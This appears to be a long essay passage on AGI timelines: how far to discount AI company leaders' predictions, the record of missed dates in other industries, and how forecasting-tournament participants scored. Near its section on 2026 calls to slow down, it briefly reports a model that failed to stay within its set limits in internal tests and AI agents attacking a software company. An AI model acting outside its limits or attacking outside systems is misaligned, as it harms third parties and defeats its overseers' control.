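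## Discounting the dates given by AI company leaders

Benchmarks do not show whether AGI is near, so some forecasters turn to the predictions of AI company leaders. These leaders see unreleased models and internal records, and several have predicted AGI within a few years. Sceptics reply that the leaders benefit from predicting early dates, and that founders in other industries had the same motive and missed the dates they predicted. They conclude that the leaders' dates are very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

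### What an early date is worth to a founder

A founder who promises AGI soon gives investors a reason to buy now and researchers a reason to join. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders hold a stake of about 10 percent, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The founders sold about $1.9 billion of shares in the offering, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on what investors expect of AI.

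Buyers were paying partly for Anthropic's expected growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so the $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times annualized revenue. In his reading, the prospectus bases the business on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

But ordinary financial news also moved the price. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, then cut that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. Anthropic also has less need to make bold promises than a company with nothing to sell. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic expected its annualised revenue to pass $50 billion that summer, up from $4 billion in July 2025.

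Founders face few consequences for missing a date. Tesla investors sued over Elon Musk's statements about self-driving cars, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

### Missed dates in other industries

Musk's promises about self-driving are the best-known example. In December 2015 he said Tesla was two years from a car that could drive itself on any road in any conditions (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). He made a new promise every year until 2025, usually for the end of that year or the next. By November 2026 Tesla was running driverless taxis in several cities in Texas and Florida, but the cars it sold to the public still needed a driver to supervise them. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder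 Than I Remembered* (2026) describes readers still debating whether the system was more than driver assistance.

Hudson Labs (2026), which makes research software for investors, lists 151 of Musk's predictions about Tesla. Of those he made between February 2019 and January 2022, 44 have a clear result, and only 8 of those 44 came true on time. Ten of the 44 were about what self-driving cars would be able to do or when robotaxis would be in service, and all ten failed.

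Many of Musk's other misses were small. He said Tesla would comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020, and it delivered 499,550. Tesla's Berlin factory opened less than three months late. Musk had much the same motive to exaggerate in each case, yet he missed some business targets by months or less and the self-driving targets by years. The motive can explain why his dates were too early, but the difficulty of the problem must explain most of the difference between the delays.

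Producers of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, have missed even more dates. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan's review for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected 273 predictions, mostly from companies. Of the 84 that had come due, 9 were right and 75 were wrong. A January 2022 update counted 90 sales predictions that had come due, of which 10 were right and 80 were wrong, and every wrong prediction was too optimistic.

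Even the first count's figure of nine successes is generous. Three of the nine were predictions only that a product was at least some number of years away. Another came from Eat Just in December 2020, the same week the company made the first sale, of a chicken nugget in Singapore. The company charged about $17 for the nugget and still lost money on it.

Dullaghan warns that the sample probably isn't representative, and it may lean toward early dates, as public predictions about AI do. The count is good evidence for discounting the dates companies give, but much weaker evidence about whether the technology will eventually succeed, since companies did start selling cultured meat.

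Fusion start-ups have also missed their target years. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) quotes a 2018 report that Helion, an American company, planned to break even on energy within three years. Helion later expected to produce a small amount of net electricity by 2024. It missed both dates, and investors then gave it hundreds of millions of dollars more. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has moved the start of its first machine from 2025 to 2027.

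Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was also chairman of the fusion company Helion until March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Helion had heated its fuel to 150 million degrees and still aimed to supply the grid by 2028. A sceptic can fairly ask why Altman's dates for AI should be more reliable than Helion's dates for fusion. One possible answer is that OpenAI already had a product with hundreds of millions of users.

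### What AI leaders predicted

AI leaders have also put dates on enough of their own claims to allow a check of their record. The table lists some of the best-known claims. "Self-reported" means that the evidence comes from the company that made the claim.

| Source and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
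| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably within two years | April 2026 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Close at Anthropic (self-reported), disputed elsewhere |
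| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that produce novel insights, likely in 2026 | December 2026 | Apparently met in mathematics (partly self-reported) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met (self-reported) |
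| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Open |

The open claims use different milestones. Altman meant AI that can do what very skilled people in important jobs do, while Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He wrote in October 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

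Amodei's claims about code are the easiest to check, though some reports overstated them. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that AI would be doing all new coding within months. Amodei had said that this "may" be so in a year, and that programmers would still decide what to build. But he did not hedge the 90 percent figure in this way, and ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found the industry far short of it after six months.

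In the autumn of 2025 Amodei said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this applied to many teams, not all. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI was writing closer to 50 percent of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its shared programs. Redwood expected reaching 90 percent to take 9 to 15 months. Amodei's failure to admit that the prediction was wrong troubled Redwood more than the error did.

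Later figures were much higher. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's own June report, *When AI builds itself*, put it at over 80 percent of merged code for May. The two figures may cover different things, but the more careful one is lower. A technology blogger had saved Amodei's claim expecting to laugh at it, but when the twelve months were up, the blogger guessed in *Claim Chowder* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that AI was probably writing at least 90 percent of all new lines of code.

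The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of progress toward AGI. Redwood Research guessed that even if that share reached 90 percent, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Other claims are too vague to grade. For example, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicting that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within about a year.

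OpenAI chose and defined its research-intern milestone, and also judged whether it had been met. It defined the milestone as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But in OpenAI's own figures for October, its agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. OpenAI may have met the milestone as it defined it, though most employers would expect more from an intern.

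Among the claims whose dates have passed, AI leaders did better on narrow tasks than on AI that surpasses people in general. They also did better than the cultured-meat companies. But these claims are an incomplete set of famous ones, and the evidence for most of the successes comes at least partly from the companies themselves.

### How large the discount should be

An incentive to exaggerate makes a statement weak evidence for its claim, but not evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years. An honest company head would predict AGI in that period 90 percent of the time if the prediction were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing the prediction should raise the forecast to 25 percent. Now suppose the head has shares to sell and would make the prediction 95 percent of the time if it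 were true and 80 percent if it were false. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and the forecast rises only to about 12 percent.

A leader's prediction that AGI is near would lower the forecast only if leaders were more likely to promise AGI when it was far away than when it was close. That could happen at a company that had stalled research and needed cash quickly. It is less plausible at companies whose sales and models were both improving.

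By the same numbers, an admission that AGI is far off is stronger evidence. The self-interested head would fail to predict near AGI 5 percent of the time if it were near and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio is then one quarter, which lowers the forecast from 10 percent to under 3, a change that a forecaster who ignores leaders altogether would miss.

Another way to discount a date is to multiply the predicted wait. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted powerful AI in about two years. If it takes twice as long, roughly the delay on the claim about 90 percent of code, it will arrive in early 2029. Self-driving, which Musk promised in 2015 within two years, has already taken more than five times as long. With a delay of that size, powerful AI would arrive in about 2036.

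Even 2036 is 24 years before the superforecasters' median of 2060 in the 2022 tournament. The milestones differ, and Musk's delay hasn't ended, so these dates are only illustrative. But a forecaster who expects AGI in 2060 needs a reason other than the usual lateness of company promises, such as a belief that current methods will fail.

### People with less to gain

If financial interest explains why company leaders give early dates, people who know as much but have less to gain should give later ones. Academics do, but they may also know less about the newest systems. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047, though for a stricter milestone than most company leaders use.

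Better-informed outsiders give dates closer to those of the company leaders. The researcher who wrote Redwood Research's criticism of Amodei gave a median of around the start of 2032 for AI that fully automates research engineering at the leading company. The superforecaster Malcolm Murray gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. These dates are a few years later than Anthropic's, so the incentive to exaggerate may account for a few years of optimism but probably not for decades.

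Some people who gave early dates or warnings had risked or given up money when they left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the Good Judgment Project's methods before joining OpenAI, left the company in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. The next year he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone.

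Shane Legg's forecast is also hard to explain by financial incentives. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he gave 2028 as his expected date for human-level AI. In 2023, after Google had bought the company, he still gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Musk, by contrast, postponed his dates for self-driving almost every year.

None of these people is fully independent of the leaders. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, and those who leave often keep the same friends and sources. Their agreement with the leaders is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but weaker evidence that the dates are right.

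### Calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 gave forecasters another way to test the leaders' sincerity. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies and for industry and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right". More than 1,100 employees also called for pacing. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

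A sceptic can answer that when a company calls its product dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. A company also gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down, and a shared limit could protect the companies already in front. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

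The companies also kept raising money. Anthropic (2026) had submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June, and went ahead with the listing ten weeks after Amodei's essay. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and might list its own shares in 2027. Selling shares doesn't show whether the leaders were sincere, because a cynical leader would do it, and so would a sincere one who needed money to build AGI before a less careful rival.

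Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of the advertising theory because it was written to sell shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

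The length proves little, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the tone is more informative. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down to sound like a normal company. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a way to attract investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasise it here.

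OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is stronger evidence than any essay, because it cost the company sales. OpenAI had reportedly told investors that growth sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, so it had good reason to release the next version. But its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face in July, and another accident could have brought lawsuits and regulation, so a company that cared only about profit might also have shelved the model.

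The decision is also stronger evidence about how well the company can control the model than about when AGI will arrive. A model that acts outside its set limits can be too dangerous to sell and still be far from AGI. Even if the leaders are sincere, their dates could be wrong. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky held no shares in AI companies in the 1960s, but their forecasts were decades too early.

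## What the choice of class did to forecasts

Forecasters who discount the leaders' dates still need their own, and participants in the 2022 tournament recorded theirs. Enough of their shorter-range forecasts can now be checked to show how well they judged AI's progress. It is much harder to tell how much the past-hype argument influenced those judgments.

### The tournament's forecasts

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers to the two questions about when AGI will arrive. The XPT's organisers use "advanced AI" to mean a single system that passes all four of their tests, including the two-hour Turing test.

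| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90 percent range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| People who answered | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People who answered | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

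"All experts" includes specialists in nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts' probability of AGI was nine times the superforecasters' by 2030, a little over twice by 2050 and only 1.2 times by 2100. Forecasters who expected AGI later but hardly doubted that it would come would produce this pattern. It therefore fits the version of the past-hype argument in which technologies arrive late, but it also fits any other reason for expecting slow progress.

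The domain experts' figures come from very few people. Their forecasts on the Bostrom question spread out during the tournament, and the standard deviation roughly tripled, but among five people a single change of mind could do that. The superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42 percent. They may have persuaded one another, or they may have drifted together because the organisers rewarded them for guessing what others would say. (Hadshar's totals of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts are probably the wrong way round, since Hadshar's companion post on AI risk has forecasts from 88 superforecasters.)

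### Why superforecasters also gave AGI 13 percent by 2070

In a follow-up survey that the organisers sent participants between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. Linear interpolation between the tournament's medians for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42 percent chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by 2070 that AGI exists, more than three times as high.

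Much of the difference probably comes from how AGI was defined. The survey defined it as a world in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI had changed things just as profoundly. A system could pass all four of the tournament's tests even if it couldn't lay bricks, or if it cost more than the worker it replaced. Bostrom might also affirm that AGI exists after seeing a system that did only desk work.

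The respondents also differed, since only about 30 of the 78 had answered the Bostrom question, and people who chose it may have been more interested in AI than the rest. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with teammates. ChatGPT came out while the survey was running, but that should have raised the forecasts, if it had any effect.

Some of the answers also contradict each other, which suggests that the superforecasters had not thought hard about definite dates. The median superforecaster put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15 percent in a single year at 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100, although the chance by the later date cannot be lower. About 26 percent of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

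A sceptic can therefore say that superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070, and an optimist can say that they gave it 75 percent by 2100. Both would be accurately quoting participants in the same tournament. Changing the question made much more difference than changing the group, since the 23 domain experts who took the survey gave 20 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 13 percent.

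### How the AI forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
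| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts gave each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but the results are not independent, because all four came from the same improvement in language models. A ratio of about 3, roughly the average for a single question, is closer to what the scores can support.

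Superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts for scores on three benchmarks in 2030, which had suggested that superforecasters weren't dismissing recent progress as hype. But superforecasters gave the nearer-term results on those benchmarks less than half the probability that experts did. They seem to have expected similar scores by 2030 but a slower rise at first.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

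Both groups expected too much of two climate technologies, hydrogen made with renewable electricity and machines that remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air (direct air capture).

| Measure for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

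The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal were part of a group that expected 32 times as much carbon capture as took place. So they were not equally skeptical of every promising technology. Perhaps the rapid fall in solar panel costs had made them hopeful about clean technology, though the scores can't show this.

Applying the same discount to every forecast would not have corrected them either. Halving the experts' figure for carbon capture would still have left it 30 times too high, while halving the pace they expected of AI would have made a poor forecast worse. A sceptic can fairly reply that direct air capture was a much-promoted technology that disappointed, and that the less trusting group was more accurate on both climate questions. The past-hype argument would have improved forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture but worsened those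 for AI, so a forecaster in 2022 needed some way to tell these cases apart to use it well.

Some of the signs discussed earlier would have helped forecasters. Very few air-capture plants existed in 2022, so their builders had little chance to learn by repetition, and many buyers were paying to meet climate pledges rather than because they needed the gas. AI developers, by contrast, were releasing improved models every few months. But picking the right signs is easy after seeing the scores, and two climate technologies and one field of AI are too few to test them.

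### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Across all questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. By comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The superforecasters must therefore have offset their worse record on AI with better results elsewhere, such as on the climate questions.

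Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done terribly on AI benchmarks, so its good score must have come from questions on other subjects. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

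Sceptics in the tournament often criticised their opponents for extending recent trends, but that method was hard to beat for forecasts of two or three years. The scores don't support extending a trend to 2060. They also don't help much in choosing between the groups' views of the distant future, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw from AI or anything else.

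### Rival explanations for the late dates

The tournament did not ask some participants to think about fusion power and others to think about aeroplanes, so it can't isolate the effect of a reference class. The written rationales also don't show which arguments changed people's forecasts.

The follow-up survey allows a rough check on the organisers' claim that expecting an AI winter was not the main reason superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk. The organisers added that views on the likelihood of AGI "do seem important". Among superforecasters who took the survey, the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median rose to 1 percent. The domain experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent under the same assumption.

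The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the assumption narrows the gap by a little under a fifth. Doubts about AGI's arrival explain some of the disagreement over risk, and past hype can explain only part of those doubts. The calculation is crude because it uses medians from a small group of experts, but it supports the organisers' statement.

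It doesn't explain the 14-year gap between the groups' dates for advanced AI. One possible cause is that superforecasters expected computing power to grow more slowly. Ajeya Cotra's model, which several teams cited, estimates when someone will be able to afford the computing power to train an AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Hadshar describes what happens when some of the superforecasters' own forecasts go into that model and its other assumptions stay the same:

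| Year | Cotra's 2020 inputs | With superforecasters' inputs | Superforecasters on Bostrom affirming AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% | 74.8% |

The figures in the last two columns are close, especially for 2050. The milestones differ, so some of the match is coincidence. But someone who accepted Cotra's model and expected slow growth in computing power could have reached the superforecasters' figure for 2050 without considering fusion or expert systems.

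The superforecasters underestimated at least one related figure. Astral Codex Ten gives their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 as $35 million, and cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $63 million. Distrust of hype might have caused that error too, because people who think a technology is overhyped expect companies to spend less on it.

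General caution could also explain why superforecasters gave lower AI forecasts than experts. Their estimates were lower on most questions in the tournament, including ones where no technology was being promoted. On one question about natural pandemics, Astral Codex Ten estimated from history that the chance by 2100 was about 20 percent. Experts gave 8 percent and superforecasters 4. Superforecasters also expected less than experts from hydrogen and carbon capture. A general tendency to expect less change than experts do would explain all of these forecasts, while AI's history of disappointment can't explain the one about pandemics.

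But the two explanations overlap. Superforecasters may have learned from years of scored questions that dramatic predictions usually fail. If so, their caution is a broader form of the past-hype argument, which they apply to wars and diseases as well as inventions. Their disagreement with experts was greatest on AI questions, though, so something more specific than general caution probably contributed there.

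Lack of knowledge about AI must have mattered too. Peter McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament, among either the experts or the superforecasters. On the day the tournament closed, the median forecast of the much larger crowd on Metaculus was 2028 for a milestone weaker than advanced AI and 2040 for a stronger one. Metaculus users are also mostly generalists, but the site attracts people who follow AI closely. Their dates suggest that being a generalist did not by itself lead to a forecast of 2060, but they don't show that knowledge made the difference, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to take part in forecasting it.

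Part of the 14-year gap may also reflect which nine AI experts took part in the tournament. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2059, almost the same as the superforecasters', though for a stricter milestone. They would presumably have given an earlier date for the tournament's easier milestone, but perhaps not as early as the nine experts' 2046.

The 14-year gap between 2046 and 2060 has many overlapping causes, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to past hype, and any division among the causes would be guesswork. The past-hype argument probably made some superforecasters' dates later, since they said it did. But slow expected growth in computing power and a general habit of caution could have produced most of the gap without it. The wording of the question had a larger measured effect than anything else.

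### A direct test

An experiment could measure how the reference class affects forecasts. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to three groups. The first would read a short history of fusion power, nanotechnology and blockchain, the second would read an equally long history of powered flight, genome sequencing and solar power, and the third would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate the chance of AGI by 2050, using the same definition of AGI. Researchers could compare the first two groups' estimates with the third's to see which history had changed forecasts.

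Suppose individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points, so the researchers could detect a ten-point effect fairly reliably. With the 30 or so superforecasters who answered the AGI questions in 2022, split into two groups of 15, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the researchers could easily have missed a ten-point effect.

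Such a test would show how easily a list of examples can sway a forecaster, but not how heavily the 2022 participants relied on examples they thought of themselves. To measure that, the researchers would have to ask each person which past cases came to mind, then supply the missing ones and see whether the forecasts changed.

### The panel's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that answers new questions about AI in regular rounds. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that in the great majority of its early forecasts, the panel expected far less than AI company leaders were warning about. They attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

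In a round held in April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' figure of 2060 from four years earlier was for a different question, so the difference does not show that they now expect AGI 13 years earlier.

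The new dates assume that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The institute first asked for the probability of this, and the median in both groups was 80 percent. An expert with the median answers would therefore give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and a 60 percent chance by 2065, the experts' 75 percent point. The chance would pass 50 percent in about 2057, seven years after the published median of 2050. Combining medians in this way is only approximate.

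The milestone also changed. AGI now meant a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. This standard is far harder to meet than the four tests of 2022, but easier than the 13 percent question, which covered all human labour. A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, using top human performance as the standard.

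Finally, the question was about what the panel would agree on, and only indirectly about what would exist. Readers had already found an error involving this kind of framing in an earlier report on the panel. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one of them thanks the institute for the revision.

Probabilities by a fixed date are somewhat better to compare. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 20.5 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In 2026 the equivalent figure for the panel's milestone was about 40 percent by 2047. The milestones and the people still differ, but a doubling suggests that forecasts did move toward earlier dates.

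The panel also repeated one question word for word, which avoids most of these problems. The question was how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. This comes close to asking forecasters which reference class AI belongs in. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase. Over those nine months, the level that superforecasters most often ranked as most likely changed from that of credit cards to that of electricity.

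Superforecasters also expected slightly faster progress than experts on METR's time horizons. They expected a system to succeed 80 percent of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030. For the end of 2026, they predicted an 80 percent horizon of 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the pace in METR's original paper but is much slower than the more recent pace. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

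Other evidence suggests that superforecasters still expect slower AI progress than experts do. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Karger's team asked 38 superforecasters and several other groups to weigh three scenarios for AI by 2030. Superforecasters leaned further toward slow progress than AI experts did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

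Todd, a member of the panel, argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some stake in this conclusion, but he also lists his own misses. He attributes one to his choice of trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster progress continued. Superforecasters who expected a seven-month doubling in 2026 may have made a similar compromise.

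The forecasters who doubted that AI would quickly change the economy have done better. Most of them predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd agrees that it has not. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the AI industry specialists in the study that Klement on Investing describes expected economic growth above 4 percent a year.

In its next round, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. It was not asked for a date for AGI. Superforecasters gave a probability of 70 percent and experts 62 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The threshold is far below extinction, so this doesn't reverse the disagreement of 2022, but superforecasters no longer give lower estimates than experts on every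 question about AI's dangers.

The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the five domain experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because the experts also thought he was unlikely to do so by then.
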